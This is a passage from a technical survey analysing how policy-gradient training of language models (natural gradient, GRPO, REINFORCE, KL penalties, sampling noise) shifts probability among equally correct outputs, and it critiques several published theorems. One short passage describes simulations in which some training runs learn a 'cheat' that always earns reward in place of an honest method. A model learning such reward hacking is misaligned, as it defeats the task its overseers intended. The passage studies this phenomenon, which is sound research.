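Outputs with equal rewards are again multiplied by the same factor. A step of size 1 takes the example from 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 to 0.34, 0.17 and 0.49. The new probabilities add up to 1 without normalization, and they can't be negative when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and η is at most 1.

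Asad and colleagues prove that the method's error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, much faster than under vanilla gradient. Their bandit theorem gives no useful bound when two outputs tie for the best reward, because its rate depends on the gap between the best output and the next best. With binary rewards, a direct calculation shows that each step multiplies the remaining error, 1 − Z, by 1 − ηZ, however many outputs are correct.

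### Which optimal policy the methods select

Longer problems involve a series of choices. A Markov decision process models such a problem as a set of states. In each state, the policy picks an action, which earns a reward and leads to another state. In *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, Müller and Cayci (2024) determine which optimal policy natural gradient reaches in this setting.

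The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, exact gradients, infinitely small steps and discounted rewards (later rewards count for less). The starting policy must give every action some probability, and every state must be reachable under any such policy. Training then provably converges to the optimal policy closest to the starting policy. Distance here is the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over states according to how often the optimal policy visits them.

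With a single prompt and one choice, this reduces to the result above. Müller and Cayci show that the closest distribution on a set of allowed outputs is the original one conditioned on that set, and that its divergence from the original is −ln Z. In the example, this is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. An even split between A and B has a divergence of 1.26, and giving everything to A raises it to 1.61.

After time t, natural gradient with no penalty reaches exactly the policy that maximises expected reward minus 1/t times the KL divergence from the starting policy. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as a KL penalty, and training for longer corresponds to a weaker penalty. For example, the policy at Z = 0.9 in the table, reached at time 3.04, is also the best policy under a KL penalty with β of about 0.33.

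Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, study a method closer to practice. The policy is a softmax of linear scores, and a second linear model, the critic, estimates values. Both are trained on one continuous run through the environment, without exact gradients. The environment must also have a linear structure. They write the policy update as mirror descent and show that, with high probability, it favours high-entropy optimal policies, even without an entropy bonus.

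Keeping proportions fixed gives the highest possible entropy over the correct outputs when the initial policy is uniform, because a uniform policy conditioned on success is uniform over those outputs. If one correct output starts twice as likely as another, natural gradient preserves that ratio, so the split stays uneven.

According to Müller and Cayci's summary, the result bounds the divergence from the highest-entropy optimal policy by the logarithm of the number of steps plus a constant. Each optimal action's probability can therefore fall no faster than one over the number of steps. This is enough to keep the policy exploring, but it does not identify the final policy. The bound would also allow the collapse in the earlier worked example, where B's probability falls more slowly, as the inverse square root of time.

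The limit is known for homotopic policy mirror descent, which Li, Zhao and Lan introduced in 2022. Müller and Cayci describe a scheme of this kind that adds a gradually weakening entropy term to the objective. For several choices of step size and entropy weight, the policy converges to the optimal policy with the highest entropy.

Adding an entropy term of weight τ to each mirror-descent step evens out the probabilities of equally rewarded outputs. By the same calculation as before, each step divides the log-ratio of two such outputs by 1 + ητ. With ητ fixed at 0.1, ten steps reduce the ratio of A's probability to the other output's from 2.0 to about 1.3. If τ falls during the run, the split still becomes even as long as the sum of ητ over all steps diverges, which is easier to arrange if the step size η grows as τ falls.

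### Single choices and whole outputs

A language model builds an output token by token, so keeping the probability ratio between two tokens fixed is different from keeping it fixed between two complete outputs. Suppose the model begins with X or Y, each with probability 0.5. It then finishes correctly with probability 0.4 after X and 0.2 after Y. Let A and B be the correct outputs that begin with X and Y, respectively. Their probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, as before.

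Both X and Y are optimal first tokens, because a model that always finished correctly could start with either. If training kept these two tokens at one to one and made both endings certain, A and B would each have a probability of 0.5. The original two-to-one ratio between A and B would disappear because it came entirely from the endings.

| Policy | X to Y | Correct ending after X | Correct ending after Y | A to B |
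|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 to 1 |
| Token proportions kept | 1 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Natural gradient, very small steps | 2 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 to 1 |

Natural gradient produces the last row. A token's advantage is how much it changes the probability of eventual success. At the start, X raises that probability from 0.3 to 0.4 and its correct ending raises it to 1, so their advantages sum to 0.7. Y lowers it from 0.3 to 0.2 and its correct ending raises it to 1, so their advantages also sum to 0.7. The log-probability of each complete output grows at a rate equal to the sum of its token advantages, so A and B grow by the same factor while X becomes more common than Y.

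The token advantages of any complete output add up to its reward minus Z if rewards come only at the end, later rewards are not discounted, and each token only extends the text. The policy also needs separate logits for every partial text. With steps of size 1 instead of very small ones, A ends up about 2.2 times as likely as B. With small steps and a discount factor of 0.9, the ratio ends at about 1.87 because discounting weakens the signal that reaches the first token.

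### Vanilla gradient with a KL penalty

A KL penalty towards the starting policy can give vanilla policy gradient the same final proportions. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a tabular softmax policy has several equally good outputs and one bad one, REINFORCE with any positive KL penalty leaves the good outputs in their starting proportions if it converges.

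At a fixed point, the penalised gradient for every logit must be zero. For output i it is π_i times the difference between r_i − β ln(π_i/π_i⁰) and the policy's average of that quantity, where π_i⁰ is the starting probability. Since π_i is positive, the difference itself must be zero. Two outputs with equal rewards must therefore have grown by the same factor. (The published proof has the wrong sign on the penalty, but the conclusion about proportions is unaffected.)

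The factor π_i makes the likelier output pull ahead during training, but it has no effect at the fixed point because it multiplies zero there. In a numerical solution of the running example with β = 0.04, A's lead grows from two to one to about seven to one, at a Z of roughly 0.98, before the penalty begins to reduce it. The lead then shrinks slowly because the vanilla gradient moves B's logit slowly while B is rare. A run that stopped near the peak would have a policy that favors A by about seven to one, even though the optimum of its objective is two to one.

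Natural gradient with the same penalty keeps the ratio at two to one. The penalty contributes −β times the change in the log-ratio since the start, which is zero as long as the ratio has not moved.

The condition that training converges also matters, because strict convergence requires exact gradients or shrinking step sizes. With sampled rewards and a constant step size, sampling noise keeps pushing the policy away from the fixed point.

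### Proportional gains in Differential Smoothing

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers a formal explanation of why reinforcement learning reduces diversity. Gai, Zeng and colleagues take the trained policy to be the exact optimum of expected reward minus a KL penalty. One of their two propositions, which they call reinforcement bias, states that if the algorithm knows every correct output, the probability each correct output gains is proportional to its probability under the base model. They conclude that likely outputs receive disproportionate boosts, which sharpen the distribution.

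The paper's proposition is correct, but it does not follow that diversity falls. When correct outputs gain probability in proportion to their starting probabilities, the log-ratios between them don't change. With β at about 0.33, for example, A goes from 0.2 to 0.6 and B from 0.1 to 0.3, so A stays twice as likely as B. Diversity also doesn't fall by the paper's own measure, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of correct outputs, divided by the square of their total probability, minus 1. This measure depends only on q, the distribution among correct outputs, which is the same before and after this training.

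The other proposition, selection bias, describes how the ratio can widen. The algorithm draws N outputs from the base model and rewards only the correct ones among them. An output with probability π appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − π)^N. With N = 8, this is 0.83 for A and 0.57 for B.

If the sample contains A but not B, which happens with probability 0.37, the algorithm treats B as incorrect, and the ratio rises from 2 to 42 at the same β. With probability 0.11, the sample contains B but not A, and B ends up more than ten times as likely as A. Both probabilities go to zero as N grows. The loss of diversity in this model therefore comes entirely from samples that contain only one of A and B. The vanilla growth law doesn't contribute, since the model goes straight to the optimum without gradient steps.

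### Does policy gradient find the closest solution?

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) finds that reinforcement learning damages a model's earlier abilities less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate given answers. To explain this, the paper offers a theorem that conflicts with the vanilla result. The theorem states that, with a binary reward, policy gradient converges to the optimal policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting one, among the policies that the model can represent.

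In the tabular example, that policy puts two thirds of its probability on A and one third on B, with a divergence of 1.20. Exact vanilla gradient converges to A alone, with a divergence of 1.61. The theorem therefore fails for vanilla gradient on softmax logits, although its conclusion holds for natural gradient.

In the proof, each round of training consists of two projections. The first finds the always-correct policy closest to the current one, which is the current policy conditioned on success. The second finds the policy in the model's family that best fits this target. A tabular policy can match the target as closely as desired, so one round brings the probabilities to two thirds and one third, and further rounds leave them unchanged.

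A policy-gradient step does much less than this. Shenfeld and colleagues show that it points in the same direction as one gradient step towards the target, but they then treat that single step as equivalent to the complete projection. In the example, a step of size 1 towards the target raises A's logit by 0.47 and B's by 0.23, so the ratio of A to B rises from 2 to about 2.5. If the target stayed fixed, further steps would eventually bring the ratio back to 2. But the next step takes its target from the new policy, in which A is already about 2.5 times as likely as B, so the drift accumulates.

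The detailed version of the theorem allows imperfect projections if their errors have a finite sum. Vanilla gradient doesn't meet this condition. The target gives no probability to incorrect outputs, so the error at each step is at least 1 − Z, the probability still on those outputs. This shrinks only as one over the number of steps, so the errors have an infinite sum. Even a finite sum would not guarantee the conclusion, because one imperfect projection with finite error could leave A and B at eight to one, and perfect projections from then on would keep them there.

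Shenfeld and colleagues warn that the shape of the set of policies a neural network can represent may prevent it from reaching the closest policy. The gap between a step and a projection is a separate problem, which arises even when the policy can represent every distribution.

One of their experiments also counts against the theorem. They trained a small network to label handwritten digits, accepting any even label for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, so each image had several equally correct answers. They then calculated the correct labelling closest to the pretrained network's predictions. Supervised training on those labels preserved performance on a second task, classifying clothing, better than reinforcement learning did. Divergence from the pretrained network closely predicted forgetting in this experiment (R² = 0.96), which suggests that reinforcement learning had settled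 on a more distant solution.

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning does not depend on the theorem. In tests on science questions with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two methods that learned from the model's own samples, GRPO and a simpler REINFORCE variant, reached a given accuracy with less divergence than the two that learned from fixed data. They did so without a KL penalty.

Vanilla gradient can stay relatively close to the starting policy even if it collapses onto one answer. Collapse onto A gives a divergence of 1.61, compared with 2.30 for supervised training on B alone and far more for training on a correct answer that the model almost never gives. In the exact tabular model, if one correct output starts out more likely than the others, the divergence exceeds the minimum by −ln q, where q is that output's initial share of the probability on correct outputs. This excess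 is at most the logarithm of the number of correct outputs, which is small for a handful of answers but can be large when a problem has a vast number of correct solutions.

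## Updates from finite samples: drift, chance and simulations

Training algorithms can't average over every output a policy could give, so they draw a group of outputs and compute each update from the counts in that group. Sampling adds chance to the drift described by the growth law. Chance can break a tie that exact updates would preserve, and it can concentrate probability even when the updates have no drift.

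### What one group does to the logits

Suppose a group of G outputs contains n_A copies of A and K correct outputs in total. Let each advantage be the reward minus the group mean, with no division by the standard deviation. Each copy of A raises A's logit and lowers all the logits in proportion to their outputs' probabilities. Incorrect outputs have the opposite effect. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the parts that affect every logit cancel, which leaves:

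change in θ_A = (η/G) n_A (1 − K/G)

The logit of an incorrect output C changes by −(η/G) n_C (K/G), and an output that is absent from the group keeps its logit. The log-ratio of A to B therefore changes by:

(η/G)(n_A − n_B)(1 − K/G)

Averaged over all possible groups, this change is η(1 − Z)(π_A − π_B) multiplied by (G − 1)/G, which is the growth law at a slightly slower rate. But a single group can produce a change in the opposite direction. In groups of eight drawn from the starting policy of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, A outnumbers B about 58% of the time, B outnumbers A about 19% of the time, and they tie otherwise.

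### The drift theorem

Lochab and colleagues state the systematic part as a theorem about GRPO. If A⁺ is the advantage that all correct outputs share, and the update adds up the group's gradients instead of averaging them, the expected change in the log-ratio is:

η A⁺ G (π_A − π_B)

The drift is positive whenever A is ahead. The paper concludes that the drift increases as the gap widens, so the log-ratio diverges faster and faster.

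The sign is right, but the acceleration depends on treating A⁺ as a constant. In GRPO, a correct output's advantage shrinks as correct outputs become more common, because the group's mean reward approaches 1. If the group is large and advantages are divided by the standard deviation, a correct output's advantage is close to √((1 − Z)/Z). The table applies this formula to the running example, using the probabilities from the exact vanilla path.

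| Z | Gap between A and B | Advantage | Gap times advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The drift increases at first, peaks when Z is roughly 0.75, and then fades. The log-ratio keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

The theorem also needs the condition that A is ahead at the current step. Lochab and colleagues assume only that A starts ahead, yet state that the drift is positive at every later step. If a run of lucky groups puts B in front, the drift then favours B, so A's early lead makes it likely, but not certain, to win.

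### How chance breaks a tie

When A and B start with equal probabilities, the drift is zero and only chance can make their probabilities differ. Lochab and colleagues prove that unequal sample counts must eventually occur. However, their proof assumes that each of m correct outputs has probability 1/m, so incorrect outputs have probability zero. Every group then contains only correct outputs, so every GRPO advantage is zero and the policy does not change, however uneven the counts are.

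A group can break the symmetry between A and B only if it contains unequal numbers of them and at least one error. Such groups are common early in training. If A and B each start with probability 0.15 and the incorrect output C starts with 0.7, about 74% of groups of eight contain unequal numbers of A and B, and nearly all of those contain an error.

The size of the resulting imbalance depends mainly on the step size divided by the group size. Halving the step size doubles the number of updates needed to reach a given Z, but each random change is half as large and contributes a quarter of the variance, so the total variance is halved. Doubling the group size also about halves the variance, because it averages out more of the noise.

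The drift then amplifies whatever imbalance chance has produced. In this example, a small log-ratio that appears at the start is about 2.8 times larger by the time Z reaches 0.9. Combining the noise with this amplification gives an estimate of the typical lead at that point, meaning a log-ratio one standard deviation from zero:

- with a step size of 1 and groups of 8, one output is about 1.9 times as likely as the other;
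- with a step size of 0.1 and groups of 64, it is about 1.07 times as likely.

These figures are a new approximate calculation and have no published source. Under exact updates the ratio would still be 1.

Geodesic shows the same pattern in simulation. It uses RLOO to train a policy with three outputs, two of which earn the same reward and start with equal probability, while the third earns less. One set of twenty runs uses a low learning rate, a large batch and many steps, and the other uses a high learning rate, a small batch and few steps. In both sets, runs with the same starting point end with probability divided differently between the two better outputs, but the results vary less with the large batch and low learning rate.

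Geodesic also simulates the task in which an honest method succeeds 80% of the time and a cheat always works. Some starting points lead to the honest method under exact updates of a given length. With small batches and large steps, some runs from the same points draw the cheat early by chance and then learn it, so a starting point that looks safe on average can still fail in some runs.

### Three correct outputs among twenty

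Lochab and colleagues simulate GRPO on a softmax policy with 20 outputs, 3 of them correct. They train for 300 steps from three starting points, with five random seeds for each. Every incorrect output has the same small starting weight. The table gives the starting distribution over the correct outputs and the number of seeds in which each one came to dominate.

| Start | First output | Second output | Third output | Winner in five seeds |
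|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | First in 3, second in 1, third in 1 |
| Mild skew | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.27 | First in 5 |
| Strong skew | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 | First in 5 |

The uniform start is the most informative because exact updates would keep all three outputs equally probable. In every run one output took over, and which one it was varied with the seed, as we would expect if the updates amplified differences that arose by chance.

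After 300 steps, the entropy of the distribution over correct outputs had fallen to about 32% of its maximum when training started from the mild skew, and to about 16% when it started from the strong skew. At these entropies, the most likely correct output has very roughly 90% and 96% of the probability on correct outputs, respectively, and the other correct outputs share the rest.

Five seeds are too few to show that the outcome from the two skewed starts is deterministic, as Lochab and colleagues call it. If the favourite had only a 60% chance of winning each run from the mild skew, it would still win all five about 8% of the time. They also don't give the learning rate or group size for the simulation, so it is hard to tell how noisy the updates were.

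They also say that, from a uniform start, the winner is whichever output the first batch happened to over-represent. Later batches matter too. In the two-output estimate above, with a step size of 1 and groups of 8, the first group accounts for a little under a third of the variance in the final log-ratio, and its share shrinks with smaller steps.

### Outputs rarer than one in a group

An output with a probability of 0.01 appears in about 8% of groups of 8 and 47% of groups of 64. At a probability of 0.001, the figures are 0.8% and 6%.

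An output absent from the sampled group keeps its logit, and its probability can rise or fall. This makes part of Lochab and colleagues' argument too strong. They argue that an output much rarer than 1/G receives effectively no gradient and loses probability whenever other outputs gain it, so its decline is irreversible. Suppose a group of eight contains one A and seven Cs, and A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. With a step size of 1, A's logit rises by 0.11 and C's falls by 0.11. Because C was the most likely output, its probability falls by more than A's rises, and B's rises from 0.100 to about 0.105 without B being drawn. The ratio of A's probability to B's still grows from 2.0 to 2.2.

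A rare correct output still gets a positive push on average, proportional to its probability. This push comes from the few times it is sampled. An output with a probability of 0.001 appears about once every 125 groups of eight on average, but each copy raises its logit by as much as a copy of any other correct output in the same group.

Late in training, the scarcity of incorrect outputs limits B's recovery more than the scarcity of samples of B. On the exact path at Z = 0.99, B has a probability of 0.065 and appears in about 42% of groups of eight. B's logit moves only if the group also contains an incorrect output, and only about 3% of groups contain both B and an incorrect output.

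As training continues, the chance of such a group falls quickly enough that the sum of these chances over all future updates is finite. This agrees with the exact analysis, in which B's logit settles at a finite value while A's keeps rising. The late stage can therefore fairly be described as irreversible, but irreversibility does not begin at 1/G.

### A theorem about collapse onto one output

The drift theorem describes an average, while a theorem by Dang and colleagues covers individual runs. It applies to a softmax policy with several correct outputs and one incorrect output, trained by REINFORCE or GRPO with no KL penalty. It states that, for a small enough constant step size, the probability of one correct output almost surely goes to 1 in each run.

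Dang and colleagues first prove that the incorrect output's probability goes to zero. Their version of REINFORCE draws one output at a time and has no baseline, so an incorrect draw, which has reward 0, changes nothing. A correct draw lowers the incorrect output's logit, so that logit can only fall. The incorrect output's probability also goes to zero under GRPO.

The next step aims to show that the odds against the current leader, (1 − p)/p, where p is the leader's probability, form a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. A supermartingale that can't go below zero must converge to a limit. If the odds also shrink on average by some definite amount whenever they are above zero, that limit must be zero, so the leader's probability approaches 1. This shrinkage is supposed to come from the leader's expected logit change being at least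 as large as its rivals' and from the variance that sampling keeps adding.

The proof of this step uses the wrong inequality. Let u be the amount by which the leader's logit gains on a rival's in one update. The rival's odds against the leader change by a factor of exp(−u), so the step needs the average of exp(−u) to be below 1. The proof shows only that the average of exp(u) is above 1, which doesn't imply this because variance in u raises both averages.

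For example, A might have a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, with a negligible probability of an incorrect output and a step size of 0.1 under REINFORCE. Drawing A lowers the odds against A from 0.1111 to 0.1089, and drawing B raises them to 0.1330. The expected odds after one draw are 0.1113, up from 0.1111, so the odds are not a supermartingale. The argument works only while errors are common enough for the drift to outweigh the variance.

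The GRPO part has another gap. Dang and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the variance of changes in the log-ratio for groups containing both correct and incorrect outputs, but then apply it to all groups. Groups with no errors produce no change, and they make up most groups once the incorrect output is rare. At Z = 0.999, only about 0.8% of groups of eight are mixed, so the true variance is more than a hundred times smaller than the variance within mixed groups. No positive constant lower bound holds as Z approaches 1.

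### GRPO still ends on one output

The theorem's conclusion also holds for GRPO, but by a different argument, in which we count only the mixed groups. Infinitely many mixed groups occur, because the incorrect output's probability is never exactly zero and can't change between them. Each mixed group lowers that probability further, and groups with two or more errors eventually stop occurring.

From then on, every mixed group has one error and G − 1 correct outputs. Each correct output has an advantage of 1/G, so each copy raises its output's logit by η/G² and multiplies that output's weight by the same factor, exp(η/G²).

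Suppose that the current leader supplies every correct output in a series of mixed groups. Each group shrinks the rivals' weights relative to the leader's by a constant factor, so the chance that a rival appears falls geometrically. These chances have a finite sum, so the leader has a positive probability of supplying every correct output in all later mixed groups. This probability has a positive lower bound that holds whatever the current weights are. If a streak breaks, the next one therefore has at least that chance of lasting forever, and with probability 1 some streak eventually does.

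Dividing by the standard deviation changes the constant but not the rest of the argument. Mixed groups become rarer as Z rises, however, so progress per update slows. GRPO concentrates on one output in the limit, but as slowly as the exact vanilla update does.

### What the baseline changes

Once errors have almost disappeared, REINFORCE without a baseline keeps moving the logits, because every correct draw still has a reward of 1. Each correct draw raises the drawn output's logit and lowers all the others, including those of other correct outputs. With the group mean as a baseline, a group containing only correct outputs leaves the logits unchanged.

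A fixed baseline changes the noise in the updates but not their average, because the policy's average of ∇ln π is zero. When A has probability 0.9 and B has 0.1, drawing A raises the log-ratio by 0.02 and drawing B lowers it by 0.18. Weighted by those probabilities, the average change is exactly zero, so the log-ratio still moves randomly but has no systematic drift.

If the incorrect output has probability zero, the theorem's conclusion is false for this version of REINFORCE. A quantity with bounded steps and no average drift must either converge to a finite value or swing without limit in both directions. The log-ratio can't converge, because at any finite value both A and B keep being sampled, and each sample moves it. So it swings, and the more probable output switches between A and B infinitely often. At each switch both probabilities are close to one half, so neither converges to 1.

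The policy still spends nearly all its time close to one output. When B is unlikely, the policy rarely samples it, so reversals take a long time. Late in training, the policy would probably look collapsed at any given moment, although the more likely output would change over a long enough run. A small remaining probability of error adds some drift towards the more likely output. A rough continuous-time estimate suggests that this drift fades too quickly to stop the reversals, but this is not a proof.

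Without a baseline, sampling keeps shifting probability among the correct outputs even after the policy has solved the prompt. A group-mean baseline makes these shifts slow down as learning does. This difference doesn't appear in the expected update.

### Two kinds of urn

Lochab and colleagues compare GRPO to a Pólya urn, a classical model of reinforcement by chance. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn of different-coloured balls, then returns it along with another of the same colour. Each draw makes its colour more likely next time, so early luck matters a great deal.

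In a Pólya urn, though, both colours keep a share of the urn with probability one. If the urn starts with two A balls and one B ball, A's share settles at a random value between 0 and 1, with an average of two thirds. It ends above 0.9 in 19% of cases and below one half in 25%. Lochab and colleagues correctly describe the limit as random, with a positive probability that one colour dominates, but this means the urn doesn't have the same dynamics as GRPO, contrary to their claim.

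The difference arises because each draw from a Pólya urn adds a fixed number of balls, whereas a softmax update adds a fixed amount to the output's logit and so multiplies its weight. If each draw instead multiplied the number of balls of the drawn colour by a constant factor, the urn would eventually produce only one colour, by the same argument as for GRPO's mixed groups.

The Pólya urn is a closer model of updates that preserve ratios. A's expected share after the next draw equals its current share, so there is no drift in A's favour. Any single urn still moves away from its starting proportions and has no tendency to return to them.

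### Ratio-preserving updates with samples

Exact natural gradient keeps A at twice B's probability throughout. Its sampled versions preserve that ratio only in an average sense, and the ratio varies by chance much more in some versions than in others.

One version of the update adds the sampled gradient directly to the probabilities, as softmax policy mirror ascent does with the exact gradient. Each correct output gains (η/G) n_i (1 − K/G), where n_i is its number of copies in the sample. For any given K, the added probability is split, in expectation, according to q, the current distribution within the correct outputs, so q has no drift.

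Its random movement is limited because the correct outputs together can gain at most 1 minus their starting mass, and groups without errors change nothing. Starting from probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 with a step size of 0.1, A's share of the correct mass ends at about 0.67, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.06 for groups of 8 and 0.02 for groups of 64. These are small-step estimates, and a practical version would have to keep the probabilities of rare incorrect outputs from going below zero. Sampling changes the proportions in each run but doesn't cause collapse at these settings.

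Another version updates the logits using one sampled output at a time. It must divide the reward by the output's probability to estimate the natural gradient correctly on average, so rare outputs receive larger steps to make up for being drawn less often. Without a baseline, drawing output i adds ηr_i/π_i to its logit.

With a step size of 1, drawing A first raises its logit by 1/0.2 = 5 and its probability from 0.2 to 0.97. Drawing B first raises its logit by 10 and its probability to above 0.999. Every later draw of the same output adds at least 1 to its logit, so the probability of drawing anything else shrinks geometrically. A direct calculation shows that at least 97% of runs never draw anything else after their first correct output.

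That output is A in about two thirds of runs and B in about one third. Averaged over many runs, the policy keeps its original proportions, but almost every individual run has collapsed. Smaller steps reduce this risk, but some chance of permanent lock-in remains at any constant step size. The calculation doesn't require equal rewards, so the policy can also lock onto an output whose reward is positive but not the highest. Exact natural-gradient updates would always eventually move the policy away from such an output.

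### Neutral drift in Distributional Creative Reasoning

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, predict that different training algorithms lose diversity in different ways. Their framework, Distributional Creative Reasoning, treats training as a flow through probability distributions over complete solutions. They apply it to GRPO and STaR (the Self-Taught Reasoner), which samples solutions, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes the model on them.

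STaR follows winner-takes-all dynamics. The log-ratio of two correct solutions' probabilities grows at a rate proportional to the gap between those probabilities, divided by the total probability of correct solutions, until one solution dominates. Under GRPO, the log-ratio stays fixed on average. The proportions are neutrally stable, meaning that the average update neither pushes them away from their starting values nor restores them after a disturbance. Sampling noise therefore moves them at random until the policy concentrates on a small subset of correct solutions.

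GRPO is neutral in this framework because the framework measures distance with the Shahshahani metric, which divides the square of each probability's change by the probability itself. Steepest ascent under this metric is natural gradient ascent, and GRPO gives equal scores to correct solutions, so they keep their relative probabilities. The usual implementation of GRPO instead takes gradient steps in the model's parameters, and in a tabular softmax policy those steps favour the more likely output.

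The contrast with STaR disappears in that setting. One gradient step on a policy's own correct outputs points, on average, in the direction of ∇ln Z, which equals ∇Z/Z. GRPO's average update is also a multiple of ∇Z, so both algorithms follow the same path at different speeds. The log-ratio's growth rate under STaR is (1 − Z)(π_A − π_B)/Z. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's equation has no factor of 1 − Z, so it predicts continued concentration even after every output is correct. Fine-tuning a policy on unfiltered samples of its own outputs does not cause such concentration on average.

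They represent the noise with a Wright–Fisher model from population genetics. In its simplest form, each generation is a random sample of the previous one. A gene variant with no advantage or disadvantage drifts in frequency until it disappears or takes over, and its chance of taking over equals its starting share.

Repeated fine-tuning could behave in exactly this way. If a model were fine-tuned each round on a new sample of 64 of its own correct solutions, and fitted the sample's frequencies perfectly, the expected product of A's and B's shares would halve about every 44 rounds. Eventually one of them would vanish, and A would survive in two thirds of cases.

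The model fits GRPO less well because the model's noise continues when every solution is correct. GRPO learns nothing from groups without errors, so its random movement fades as Z approaches 1. In the sampled natural-gradient example with the group mean as a baseline, the proportions settled near their starting values instead of drifting to fixation. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar are right that neutral updates do not protect against chance, but how far the policy drifts depends on the step size, the group size and whether updates continue after the prompt has been solved.

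## From a table of logits to a language model

The results so far assume a separate logit for each output, and most concern one prompt and one plain gradient step per batch. A language model instead computes all its probabilities from shared parameters and generates its outputs token by token. It learns from many prompts at once, usually with an adaptive optimizer and often with several steps per batch. Shared parameters matter most, because a model with a separate logit for each complete output could hardly learn.

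### One logit per sequence or one per method

A 500-token solution whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a total probability of about 10⁻²³. In a table with one logit per sequence, the log-ratio of two such correct solutions would hardly change, because their probabilities differ by so little.

Suppose the running example describes methods instead of single outputs. The model solves a problem by substitution (A) with probability 0.2 and by elimination (B) with probability 0.1, and fails (C) with probability 0.7. Each outcome consists of a million equally likely sequences. With one logit per sequence, the log-ratio of a substitution sequence to an elimination sequence initially grows at a rate of 0.00000007, a millionth of the earlier 0.07.

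Learning slows down by the same factor. The policy goes through the same distributions as before, but it reaches Z = 0.9 after about 10 million units of time instead of 10. At that point substitution is still five times as likely as elimination. So at ordinary step sizes, both drift and learning in the sequence table are almost zero.

The sequence table can also favour the wrong method. Suppose there are four million ways to write the substitution solution, each with probability 0.00000005, and one million ways to write the elimination solution, each with probability 0.0000001. Substitution is still twice as likely overall, but each elimination sequence is twice as likely as each substitution sequence, so elimination gains. By Z = 0.9 the ratio of substitution to elimination has fallen from 2.0 to about 1.1, and in the limit elimination takes everything. (These figures, like the other worked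 numbers below, are new calculations.)

If the policy has one logit per method, it first picks a method and then draws a sequence from that method's fixed distribution. The three-output results then apply directly to the methods, at the original speed, no matter how many ways each solution can be written. Barzdukas and colleagues study a mixture of this form. Each component's reward is an average over the training prompts, so two components can have equal rewards even if they succeed on different prompts.

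Rich-get-richer dynamics are therefore fast enough to notice only when many sequences share a choice. In a language model, that choice could be a single token that commits the solution to one method.

### The growth law for a single token

Let p(s) be the probability that the model reaches a prefix s, meaning the text written so far. Let Q(s, a) be its chance of eventual success if the next token is a, and let V(s) be the average of Q over the possible next tokens. If the policy has separate logits for every prefix, the slope of expected reward with respect to a's logit is p(s) π(a|s) (Q(s, a) − V(s)). For two tokens a and b that both lead to certain success, this gives:

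d/dt ln(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = p(s)(1 − V(s))(π(a|s) − π(b|s))

This is the tabular growth law, except that the drift is also proportional to how often the model reaches the shared prefix, and the failure rate is the one that remains at that prefix. The table shows the drift between two tokens with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1.

| Chance of reaching the prefix | Success rate after the other tokens | Drift |
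|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0007 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If both tokens lead to success with the same probability Q below 1, the factor 1 − V(s) becomes Q − V(s). Suppose the model can choose only between X and Y, and it makes an arithmetic slip half the time after either. Half of all attempts then fail regardless of which token is more likely, so Q equals V(s) and exact updates produce no immediate drift.

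A drift can still develop indirectly, because the model trains more on the method it uses more often. Consider two methods, X and Y, that start with equal success rates and could both reach 100%. If the model initially chooses X two thirds of the time and Y one third, training initially improves the success rate after X twice as fast as the rate after Y. X then has the higher success rate, so its probability rises too. In a numerical solution with separate logits for the first choice and for each ending, X is a little over three times as likely as Y when overall success reaches 90%.

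### How an update on one output changes another

Prefixes late in a solution are nearly as rare as complete sequences, so separate logits for every prefix would also learn too slowly. A language model learns faster because an update based on one output changes the probabilities of others. For a small step of size η, the chain rule gives:

Δ ln π(y) ≈ η Σ π(y′)(r(y′) − Z) K(y, y′)

The sum runs over all outputs y′. The empirical neural tangent kernel, K(y, y′), is the inner product of the gradients of ln π(y) and ln π(y′) with respect to the model's parameters. It measures how much a step that makes y′ more likely also makes y more likely.

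In a tabular softmax policy, K(i, j) = δ_ij − π_i − π_j + Σ_k π_k², where δ_ij is 1 if i and j are the same output and 0 otherwise. Because the advantages average to zero, the terms that don't depend on j cancel, leaving Δ ln π_i = η π_i(r_i − Z) plus a term that is the same for every output. Subtracting one output's change from another's gives the growth law.

Several papers use versions of this formula. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) derives one for supervised fine-tuning on multi-token answers. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) gives a token-level version for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and treats the kernel as nearly constant during training. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the error from using only the initial gradients by a constant times the squared distance the parameters have moved.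 The formula is therefore reliable for a short run, but a long run can change K.

K also explains why one logit per method is a reasonable simplification. If the logits of all sequences using the same method have identical gradients with respect to the parameters, each sequence's logit moves in proportion to the total probability of its method, 0.2 or 0.1, instead of its own tiny probability. Even weak similarity is enough. If the similarity between two substitution sequences is only 0.001 of a sequence's similarity to itself, the other substitution sequences together still contribute about a thousand times as much to the change in a sequence's logit as the sequence itself does.

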